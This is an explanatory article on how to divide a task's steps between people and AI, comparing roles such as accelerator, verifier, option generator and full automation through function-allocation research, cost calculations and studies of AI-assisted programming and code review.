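# Dividing a task between people and AI: which steps the AI should do, check, offer options for, or run alone

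## What roles can an AI take in one step of a task?

Dividing a task between people and AI means deciding whether a person, an AI system, or both will do each part of the work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this problem function allocation and have worked on it since the early 1950s, at first for air traffic control. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has brought the problem into clinics, offices and design studios. It has also made the problem harder, because one assistant can now write a document, look for mistakes in a colleague's draft, suggest alternatives, or send the finished version on its own.

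Deciding to "use AI" for a whole job leaves most of the division of work undecided. The useful unit is the *step*, the smallest piece of a task that someone can assign separately to a person or an AI. A *workflow* is the ordered series of steps that produces a finished result. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of judgment. For example, writing up a patient's visit is one step if the doctor has the AI write the whole note, but two if the doctor decides what to include and the AI only words it.

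### Four roles, and the step without AI

In any step of a task, somebody produces the work, somebody usually checks it, and somebody decides whether it takes effect. An AI can take on different parts of this, and the names for the resulting roles (accelerator, verifier, option generator, fully automated step) are working labels, not established terms. A clinic visit and making a book cover can illustrate all of them.

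An *accelerator* does a step under a person's direction, and the person checks and accepts the result. During the clinic visit, the AI drafts the note, and the doctor reads it, corrects a wrong date, and signs it. For the book cover, the AI retouches the design the art director has chosen, perhaps extending the sky to make room for the title, and a designer checks the image before accepting it.

An AI acting as a *verifier* checks something a person has produced and raises an alert when it finds a likely error. When a doctor writes a prescription, the AI compares it with the patient's allergies and other medicines. When a designer prepares a print file, the AI checks its page size, spine width and image resolution against the printer's specification. The person decides whether to act on an alert, and the AI makes no changes itself.

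An *option generator* produces several candidates and leaves the choice to a person. For example, the AI lists treatments that would suit the diagnosis, and the doctor and patient pick one. Or it proposes eight cover designs from the publisher's brief, and the art director picks one or rejects them all. This role differs only slightly from the accelerator, which leaves a person to judge and fix a single result rather than compare several.

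A *fully automated step* is one that the AI completes and puts into effect without a person reviewing that instance. For example, the software exports the cover files in the formats that the printer and the online shops require, or sends a patient a reminder of the next appointment. The clinic manager may still supervise the system by writing the reminder's template and reading the complaints every month, but nobody reviews the individual reminders before they go out.

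Some steps stay *human-only*, meaning a person does them without AI. The doctor takes the patient's history, asking what hurts and since when. The publisher writes the brief for the cover.

| Role of the AI | Who produces | Who checks | Who decides | Clinic visit | Book cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | AI | Person | Person | Drafting the note | Retouching the chosen design |
| Verifier | Person | AI | Person | Checking the prescription | Checking the print specification |
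| Option generator | AI | Person, by comparing | Person | Listing treatments | Proposing designs |
| Fully automated step | AI | No person | AI | Sending the reminder | Exporting the files |
| None (human-only step) | Person | Person | Person | Taking the history | Writing the brief |

The AI's role depends on how a step is set up, not on which software is used. One language model could fill all four roles during a single visit, and a small change in the set-up can move a step from one role to another. For example, if the clinic's system sent the first treatment on the list straight to the pharmacy, the step would change from generating options to being fully automated, even though the model and the list were the same.

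### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

The best-known early attempt to divide tasks between people and machines is *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report edited by Paul Fitts (1951). It contains eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, doing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

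Taken literally, the Fitts list is a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his colleagues also warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future" (quoted in de Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). Machines can now do some of what the list assigned to people. Computers took over long-term storage decades ago, and current AI models routinely recognise patterns.

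Sidney Dekker and David Woods also object to the comparison itself. They deny that people and computers have fixed strengths, since handing a job to a computer gives the people around it new strengths and weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains what people have automated, but not as a guide for engineering decisions. Anyone planning the clinic visit needs more than such an explanation. The list also assigns each function entirely to a person or a machine, so it leaves out the options between a human-only step and a fully automated one.

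Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer division, with ten levels of automation, in their work on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that systems were either automated or not, and never meant the levels to guide design.

At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 up it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

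Most of the roles clearly match levels on this scale. Level 1 is the human-only step, and levels 2 and 3 describe an option generator. Level 5 describes an accelerator, since a person must accept a single result before it counts, and levels 7 to 10 are degrees of full automation. Level 4 could be an accelerator or a very limited option generator. Level 6 is hard to place because its role depends on whether the person uses the time allowed for review. If the doctor has thirty seconds to stop a prescription and reads it, she has reviewed it, but if she is busy with another patient, the step runs unattended. No level describes the verifier, because from level 2 upward the computer proposes or acts and any checking falls to the person.

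*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can then choose a separate level of automation for each stage. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) gives office examples, such as a dashboard that presents sales figures, software that looks for patterns in large volumes of data, and a support tool that recommends a decision. In an example from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), software carries out an action that the user has decided on (level 10), and the same software then only suggests an insight from the data (level 4).

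The option generator automates the deciding stage at a low level, while the unattended reminder is highly automated through to the acting stage. An accelerator that drafts a note does much of the analysing and all of the typing, but the doctor still makes the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. With the accelerator, for example, the doctor who used to write notes now proofreads them.

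The verifier fits into these stages but has no category of its own. An AI that checks prescriptions acquires information (the prescription, the allergy record), analyses it, and stops there. An AI that summarises the patient's file before the visit, when nobody has prescribed anything yet, goes through the same stages. The model puts both in the same category because it is based on how far the computer goes through the work, not on whether a person has already done it.

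Part of the reason may be how engineers have defined automation. The US aviation regulator's design standard, in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), defines it as a device independently accomplishing a function "formerly carried out by a human". That definition makes it natural to measure how much work the machine has taken over, and an AI second reader barely counts by that measure because the doctor still does the original work.

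Recent scales for AI agents, systems that carry out several actions towards a goal, mostly still arrange their levels along a single line. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts five levels named after the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. *Data Agents* (2026) models its six levels on the standard for driving automation. At its assistance level, people execute and verify everything the AI suggests. Ten levels may be more than designers need. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found only five of the ten among interactive tools for exploring data, and noted that researchers had explored the more autonomous levels less.

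### Three recent schemes

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) divides AI roles into three types instead of placing them along a single line: autonomous AI, which works with minimal oversight; assistive or collaborative AI, which works alongside people; and adversarial AI, which offers counterarguments to a human decision. The paper matches these roles to tasks by risk and complexity. Adversarial AI, which is typically used for a second opinion on a medical diagnosis, is closest to the verifier, but its role is broader. A verifier flags a likely error in a prescription, whereas an adversarial AI might argue for a different diagnosis even when the doctor's was reasonable. The paper includes AI that proposes options for people to decide on only as a hybrid, for complex tasks of intermediate risk.

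The list of roles has to include steps that people do entirely without AI. Afroogh and colleagues see no justification for working this way, but they cite a finding that doctors should avoid AI altogether for intermediate-risk patients whose condition is most uncertain, and they accept that parents may prefer to read a bedtime story themselves.

*SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026) classifies tasks by what the person already knows. It builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's distinction between what a learner can do alone, what she can do with help, and what she cannot do even with help. A task that the AI can do counts as Complement if the learner could also do it alone and can verify the output, as Aid if she knows part of it, and as Substitute if she could not do it at all. For example, asking an AI for help with an interactive dashboard is Aid for someone who can program a chart but not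 a dashboard, and Substitute for someone who cannot program. Non-negotiable tasks, such as mentoring, personnel decisions and ethical reviews, stay between people.

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes a task along eight dimensions, including how well-defined it is, how much auditing it needs and who has the authority to decide. Its scale of authority has twenty levels, ten with a person in charge and ten mirror images with the AI in charge. When a person is in charge, the AI may offer many options, a few or one. The person's decision may also require the AI's approval or be subject to its veto. Approval and veto are checking roles with more power than the verifier's. Pharmacy software with a veto could block a prescription, whereas a verifier can only raise an alert.

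Doshi and Moore compare two studies of call centres in which AI played different roles. In one, an AI voice agent phoned people to gauge their interest in a financial product, and human staff took over the resulting leads without verifying them, so the AI's step was fully automated. In the other, the AI suggested replies and supporting documents, which a human agent used or ignored. Its role there was somewhere between an accelerator and an option generator.

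| Scheme | Sorts tasks by | Nearest to the option generator | Nearest to the verifier | Nearest to the human-only step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afroogh and colleagues | Risk and complexity | A hybrid case | Adversarial AI | None |
| SCAN (Tsim and Gutoreva) | What the person and the AI each know | None | None | Non-negotiable |
| Task Tensor (Doshi and Moore) | Eight dimensions | Many or few AI-aided options | AI approval or veto | No AI assistance |

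Unlike the older scales, the four roles separate checking from doing. A clinic can decide who writes a prescription and, separately, who checks it, instead of placing both decisions on one scale from manual to automatic. The Task Tensor also allows this separation, because it treats auditing as its own dimension and lets either the person or the AI do it. The only advantage of the four roles over the Task Tensor is that they are quicker to apply than its eight continuous scales.

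A short list of roles doesn't include a rule for choosing among them, which depends on features of the step such as how much harm an error would do. It also leaves out initiative, which Afroogh and colleagues separate from control over the work and from the final decision. An AI that noticed falling sales and proposed new covers unasked would get the same label as one that waited for the publisher's brief. The list also fits poorly when there is no product to accept, as when a doctor asks an AI to explain a rare disease. Nor does it have a separate label for an AI that checks another AI's work. If no person sees the result, the two AIs together make the step fully automated.

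SCAN exposes a more serious gap in the "accelerator" label, which records that a person checks the result but not whether she is able to. An experienced doctor reading a drafted note may notice that a symptom is missing, while a student on her first placement may approve the same note because she doesn't know enough to spot the omission. Tsim and Gutoreva describe the general failure as classifying a task as Complement or Aid but giving it only the oversight of Substitute. The clinic's chart lists the student's step as an accelerator, but in practice the step gets little more checking than the appointment reminder. The same can happen in an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output.

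## Which features of a step decide who should do it?

Before a clinic asks a student to approve a drafted note, someone should find out what could happen if the note omits a symptom, whether the student would notice the omission, and whether anyone could correct the note later. Similar questions apply to any step, and researchers have tried to put them in order.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when someone delegates it: complexity, criticality (how bad a failure would be), uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the task needs, and how sensitive that background is) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference).

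Some of these characteristics do little to help choose between roles. Cost, resource requirements and constraints mostly settle whether an AI can or may do the step at all. Complexity and uncertainty matter because they make errors more likely, but the AI's past results are a more direct measure of that likelihood. Duration is how long the work takes, but the choice of role depends on how long the result can wait. That leaves criticality, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity, plus two additions: the time available and the AI's record on this kind of step. Tomašev and colleagues discuss an AI's record as part of its reputation, not as a characteristic of the task.

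### Seven features and the roles they favour

| Feature of the step | At one extreme | At the other |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Low: fully automated | High: accelerator or verifier |
| Verification cost | Quick to check: accelerator | As slow to check as to do: a person does it, perhaps with a verifier |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo: fully automated | Permanent: a person approves it first |
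| Time available | Seconds: fully automated | Hours: any role |
| Fact or preference | Fact: any role | Preference: option generator |
| Who holds the context | The AI can read it: accelerator or fully automated | It is in someone's head: human-only or verifier |
| The AI's record on this kind of step | Long and good: fully automated | Short or poor: human-only, or accelerator with full review |

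The *severity of an error* covers all its consequences, whoever bears them. A wrong time in an appointment reminder sends a patient on a wasted trip, while a wrong dose can kill. If errors are minor, reviewing every instance is a greater burden than the errors it would prevent, so the step can run unattended. As errors become more serious, review becomes worthwhile, and the remaining choice is whether the person or the AI should do it.

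*Verification cost*, the time and skill needed to find out whether a result is right, limits how much an accelerator can save. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models for OpenAI on professional tasks that took experts about seven hours on average. Comparing two finished versions took an expert more than an hour. OpenAI announced that the models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that *GDPval*'s own figure for GPT-5 falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. By his calculation, the review time alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times even if the model never made a mistake. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but only faster checking can raise that limit.

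*Reversibility* limits the harm from an error, provided somebody notices the error. A publisher can replace a faulty cover image in an online shop within minutes, but not on 5,000 printed copies. Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign a failed step automatically if its effects are reversible, but would stop the work or call a person if the step is both critical and irreversible. It often helps to divide a step just before it becomes irreversible. Drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not, so an AI can draft it freely while a person remains responsible for sending it.

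The *time available* can rule out roles that would otherwise be better. If a bank has two seconds to accept or refuse a card payment, nobody can review the AI's decision in time, however serious a mistake would be. The bank can still reduce the harm from a mistake, for example by having the AI put a suspicious payment on hold instead of refusing it.

What checking a step involves depends on whether success is a *fact or a preference*. A designer can measure a cover's spine width, but only the art director can say whether she likes the picture. Many steps involve both. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rank finished work, the experts also weighed style, format and relevance, and they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The disagreement suggests that correctness was not the only standard, though some of it may come from careless grading.

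*Context* is the background that a step needs. A doctor may know that a patient's husband has just died, which is not in any file but changes what she would write. She can spend a few minutes typing it in for the AI, or write that part herself. The GDPval tasks came with their full context, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less. Sometimes the AI can have more context than the doctor, since it can read 400 pages of records that no doctor has time to open. A reviewer also needs context to see what is missing. Tomašev and colleagues add a privacy concern, since a step that needs a lot of sensitive background exposes more of it to whoever does the step.

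The *AI's record* has to come from the same kind of step. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of financial paperwork. One model got 93% of items right overall but only 32% when reconciling account balances. It did about as well as chance at judging whether a statement balanced, and far worse at giving the size of the discrepancy. A single success is also weak evidence. Of 72 combinations of model, task and set-up, 57 produced a fully correct result in a single run on a single case, but only 32 met Ahuja's own stricter standard of at least 99% accuracy across repeated runs. The test documents were mostly synthetic and tidier than real ones, so the gap would probably be wider on real paperwork.

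### HAIF's decision matrix

The seven features can conflict. A step may be easy to check but disastrous to get wrong, or its output may be impossible to judge even though errors would be harmless. *HAIF* (Human–AI Integration Framework; Bara, 2026) offers a lookup table for such cases. A team rates each task on how well-defined it is, how easy its output is to verify, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this type of task, which is rated from "unproven" through "emerging" and "established" to "mature".

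Depending on its ratings, a step is assigned to one of four tiers of autonomy, or AI is banned from it. In Tier 1, a person does the work with some help from the AI. In Tier 2, the AI acts as an accelerator, producing the output for a person to review in full. In Tier 3, people review only a sample, initially 20%. In Tier 4, they handle exceptions and audit periodically. Most instances in Tiers 3 and 4 are therefore fully automated.

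The most permissive row covers well-defined, easily verified tasks where AI has a mature record. These tasks go to Tier 4 if the consequences of an error are low and to Tier 3 if they are medium. Even in this row, a task goes to Tier 2 if they are high, and a person reviews every output.

Another row covers tasks that are moderately well-defined and moderately easy to verify, where the AI's record is only emerging. These tasks require full review (Tier 2) when the consequence is low, fall under Tier 1 when it is medium, and are banned for the AI when it is high. Drafting referral letters might belong in this row if the AI has just begun doing it.

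A third row applies to any task that is poorly defined or hard to verify. Even with a good record, it allows only Tier 1, or no AI at all if an error would be serious. This is sensible, because a record is weak evidence when nobody can verify the results.

The matrix has no separate category for checking work or offering options. Both fall under Tier 1, where "help from the AI" could mean checking a prescription or proposing eight covers. The matrix also leaves out some combinations, such as a well-defined, easily verified task on which the AI has an emerging record. Bara himself departs from the matrix in his worked scenario of a software team, where the AI helps with a script that alters live customer data. This is a high-consequence task on which the AI's record is emerging, and the only row that mentions an emerging record would have ruled out the AI's help.

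Bara published HAIF without testing it in the field and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. Its questions are useful in a planning meeting, but there is no evidence yet that teams using HAIF make fewer errors.

### Comparing the roles in minutes

Measuring how much one role gains over another requires numbers for the features, rather than a matrix of "low", "medium" and "high". Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, did this for fault detection. They weighted the probability that a person or a machine would miss a fault or raise a false alarm by how harmful each mistake would be, then compared the expected values. The same kind of calculation works for the four roles.

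The figures in this example are invented. Let *L* be the loss, in minutes of work, from an error that nobody catches. A person takes 30 minutes to do the step and gets it wrong 4% of the time. The AI gets it wrong 3% of the time, and its running time counts as zero. Reviewing the AI's work takes 6 minutes and catches 60% of its errors. When the review catches an error, the person redoes the step correctly in 30 minutes. An AI verifier catches 70% of the person's errors and raises alerts on 10% of steps, and each alert takes 3 minutes to deal with.

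| Role of the AI | Expected cost in minutes | L = 100 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated step | 0.03 × L | 3 | 300 |
| Accelerator | 6 + (0.03 × 0.6 × 30) + (0.03 × 0.4 × L) | 8 | 127 |
| Verifier | 30 + (0.1 × 3) + (0.04 × 0.3 × L) | 32 | 150 |
| None (human-only step) | 30 + (0.04 × L) | 34 | 430 |

When an error loses less than two hours of work (L = 100), full automation takes the least time overall, counting time lost to errors. When an error loses about four weeks of full-time work (L = 10,000), the accelerator takes the least time, and full automation takes more than twice as long. The AI is slightly more accurate than the person in both cases, so assigning the step to whoever does it better would mean automating it both times.

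Automation and review break even when L, the time lost per error, is about 363 minutes. Skipping the review saves about 6.5 minutes per step but lets through 1.8 more errors per hundred steps, and 6.5 divided by 0.018 is roughly 363. Lijo recommends reporting this break-even point for any AI tool so that readers can compare it with the time they would lose to an error. In his example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it is worth using only if each error loses less than 600 minutes.

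The choice between the accelerator and the verifier depends mainly on the reviewer. With the figures above, both let through errors in 1.2% of steps, and the accelerator is better by about 24 minutes because the AI does the typing. But if the reviewer catches only 30% of the AI's errors, the accelerator comes to about 216 minutes at L = 10,000, compared with 150 for the verifier. At that L, the accelerator is better only if the reviewer catches more than about 52% of errors, so a designer needs evidence of how many errors reviewers typically catch.

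*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for delegated work, adding the time the AI takes, the time to check its work, and the time to redo any work found to be wrong. But its model also allows the redone work to fail. With a 4% failure rate for redone work, the accelerator's 127 minutes would become about 134.

They also prove that a tiny difference in someone's ability to check can switch her best choice between doing the work, delegating it with checks, and delegating it without. If she bore the loss from errors herself, the switch wouldn't matter much, because the options are almost equally good near the switching point. Huang and colleagues are concerned with workers who don't bear that loss. Suppose a missed error means a loss of 10,000 minutes for the clinic but only 100 for the reviewer, in the form of an awkward meeting.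 Her expected loss is 3 minutes if she skips the review and 8 if she does it, so she rationally skips it, and the clinic's expected loss rises from 127 minutes to 300. Anyone using the formula has to decide whose loss *L* represents, and then make sure the reviewer has a reason to care about it.

The verifier's real catch rate also depends on whether a person acts correctly on its alerts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food-aid payments in the United States, separates the chance that the AI flags a detectable error from the chance that a reviewer then corrects it. With each at 80%, only 64% of detectable errors are fixed. When reviewers worked only from the AI's flags, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if either chance was lowered to 60%, and 21 did if either was raised to 100%. In the invented example, if the person acted correctly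 on only 80% of the verifier's true alerts, its real catch rate would be 56% and its cost at L = 10,000 would rise from 150 to about 206.

The review could also last longer than 6 minutes. In Lijo's model, a reviewer's chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. If 6 minutes finds 60% of errors, 12 minutes finds 84%. At L = 10,000, the best review would last about 25 minutes and cut the accelerator's total from 127 minutes to about 32, so most of the 127 minutes comes from reviewing too quickly. The model is probably too optimistic for many real steps, where more time may not help. The student with the drafted note, for example, could read it for an hour and still not know which symptom was missing.

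The formula also gives the error rate below which an AI can work unreviewed. At L = 100, a six-minute review is worthwhile only if the AI errs on at least about 14% of steps, but at L = 10,000 that threshold falls to about one step in a thousand. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, showing such a low error rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 checked drafts with no errors, which is more than most clinics will ever have for a single kind of step.

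### When preference defines success

The formula applies only to errors that exist whether or not anyone notices them. A wrong dose is wrong before the pharmacist sees it, so it makes sense to ask how often the AI produces one and how often a person catches it. But when an art director rejects a cover, it is a failure only because she dislikes it. She can't miss that kind of failure, although she may change her mind later, and the AI has no error rate until she has looked.

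Averages are also the wrong measure for an option generator. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the art director likes one AI cover in five. A fully automated step would then fail 80% of the time. But if the AI proposes eight covers and her chances of liking each are independent, she will like at least one 83% of the time. The covers will probably resemble one another, which lowers that figure, so their variety matters as well as their average quality. The formula leaves out variety and the chance that seeing the options changes what she wants. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly subjective task, such as designing a logo, to need a person who says what is valued and gives feedback over several rounds.

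Part of the formula still applies when the options serve a factual goal. A list of treatments that leaves out the right one contains an error, which a doctor may or may not catch. But the choice between two treatments that work equally well and have different side effects still belongs to the patient.

People also have preferences about who does the work. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed Americans about 100 tasks, with about five people answering for each. On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any task, and most wanted to lead while the AI helped. Their answers correlated with their trust in the AI and whether the task needed social skills or creativity. The risk of the task, which dominates the cost formula, had no significant correlation with how much they would delegate. The survey predates today's assistants, so people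 may now accept more automation.

These preferences help explain why human-only steps exist. In the invented example, adding a verifier beats working alone whenever an error would waste more than about 11 minutes, which is true of nearly all work worth doing carefully. But someone can still reasonably write a wedding poem without AI, because the purpose is to write it themselves.

### The objection of Dekker and Woods

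Every comparison so far rests on the assumption that one party can hand a step to another while the rest of the work stays the same. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this idea of substitution. They argue that calculating who should do what cannot work because the important effects of automation, such as changes in people's skills and routines, are qualitative. They would have designers stop refining the lists and ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

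A doctor who writes her own notes may realise halfway through a sentence that the symptoms don't fit her diagnosis. If the AI writes the note, she loses that chance to notice. So even if the clinic gives the AI only the writing step, the diagnosis may get worse.

De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of cooperation give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. They also show that Fitts and his colleagues anticipated some of the problem in the report containing the Fitts list, where they warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their manual skill, and that people might not be able to take over from a complex machine when it broke down. Fitts and his colleagues divided up the functions anyway. A clinic that has bought the software also has to divide up the work somehow, even if Dekker and Woods are right about what will follow.

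The formula can account for part of the objection if its numbers describe people working under the new arrangement. The person's 4% error rate comes from working alone. With a verifier behind her she may take less care, and if her error rate doubled to 8%, the total for the step with a verifier at L = 10,000 would rise from 150 minutes to about 270. That is still less than the 430 minutes for a human-only step, and the total would exceed 430 only if her error rate passed 13%. The formula can also account for new chores, since Lijo's model includes the minutes spent instructing the AI and waiting for it, which the invented example set to zero.

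But a clinic can measure such numbers only after it has changed the work, so the formula is more useful for judging a trial's results than for predicting them. A trial of drafted notes would have to count errors in diagnosis as well as errors in the notes, because the formula for one step leaves out any harm to other steps. Most trials may also be too short to show a loss of skill.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that the AI would otherwise do, to keep their skills up. At L = 100, each such step takes 34 minutes instead of 3. Under the formula, the extra 31 minutes are wasted unless someone also assigns a value to having a person who can do the step unaided when the AI is unavailable.

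## When should the AI do the work and a person check it?

When AI is used as an accelerator, a person specifies the work, the AI generates a draft, and the person inspects, corrects and accepts it. Generating the draft is often the shortest step, so using the AI saves time only if specifying, inspecting and correcting together take less time than doing the work by hand.

Suppose a doctor takes 20 minutes to write a referral letter herself (the figures are invented). Instructing the AI takes her 2 minutes and checking its draft takes 6, so a good draft saves her 12 minutes and a useless one wastes 8. She saves time overall if fewer than 60% of the drafts are useless. But if checking takes 16 minutes, because she has to look up every test result in the file, she saves time only if fewer than 10% are useless. Slow checking can therefore make even a very good AI a waste of time, while a mediocre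 one can still help with work that is quick to check.

This sum leaves out the harm from errors the doctor misses, which the cost formula for the four roles covers. It also assumes she does something useful while the AI works.

### Trials with programmers

Software is the best field for testing this role, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record who wrote, reviewed and released each piece of code. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. They picked 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

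That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

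Self-reports give much higher figures. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much the value of their work increased were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people also using AI for quick jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs. A METR (2026) analysis of work transcripts from seven of its own staff put the time savings on AI-assisted tasks at 1.5 to 13 times, which its author treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

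METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the trial measures how much a better model helps, not how much time AI saves over working by hand. The task is also unusually easy to check, because a timer shows whether the script is faster. AI very probably saves experienced programmers time now, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much.

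### From written code to finished software

Faster programming does not bring a matching rise in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared their output. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

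| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The most quoted contrast is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. It is slightly unfair because the commits include the work of agents that run alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school, that the researchers did not calculate those agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software directly. Without the agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

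Review can become the bottleneck when AI does the work and a person checks it. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If AI doubles the writing to 20, the team finishes only 12, 20% more than before, and the review queue grows by 8 every week.

Demirer and colleagues use a less rigid version of this idea. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two can partly replace each other. How easily they do so depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Their data fit a value of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

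(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ = −3.

The parameter θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the stage before it. With θ at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. These figures understate the long-run gain, because a firm can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

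Data from inside companies show the same pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that reached working software did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

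People may not use software even after it is released. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, though only barely in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

### A company that doubled its output

Review changed most visibly at a mid-sized business-software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers chose when to start using AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after starting, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose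 AI use had stayed the same in those months.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

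The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022, but a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The slowdown in METR's 2025 study also came from mature projects. Much of what a programmer needs to know about an old system is probably known to colleagues but not written down, which makes the work harder to specify and the draft harder to check.

The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, the company later handled 310, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

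Many of the people who submitted the AI's code presumably read it first, but the records don't show whether they did. When they didn't, the AI was running the step alone instead of speeding up their work.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure misses faults that were fixed in other ways or not yet found, and code that works but is hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the missing human reviews may never have caught much.

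When people did review AI-written pull requests, merging took about 20% longer after the first review than it did for other pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues blame the delay on overstretched reviewers rather than bad drafts. But Chen and Stratton found that more changes needed revision, which suggests that the drafts are part of the problem too. Adding reviewers would shorten a queue, but improving weak drafts requires clearer instructions or a better model.

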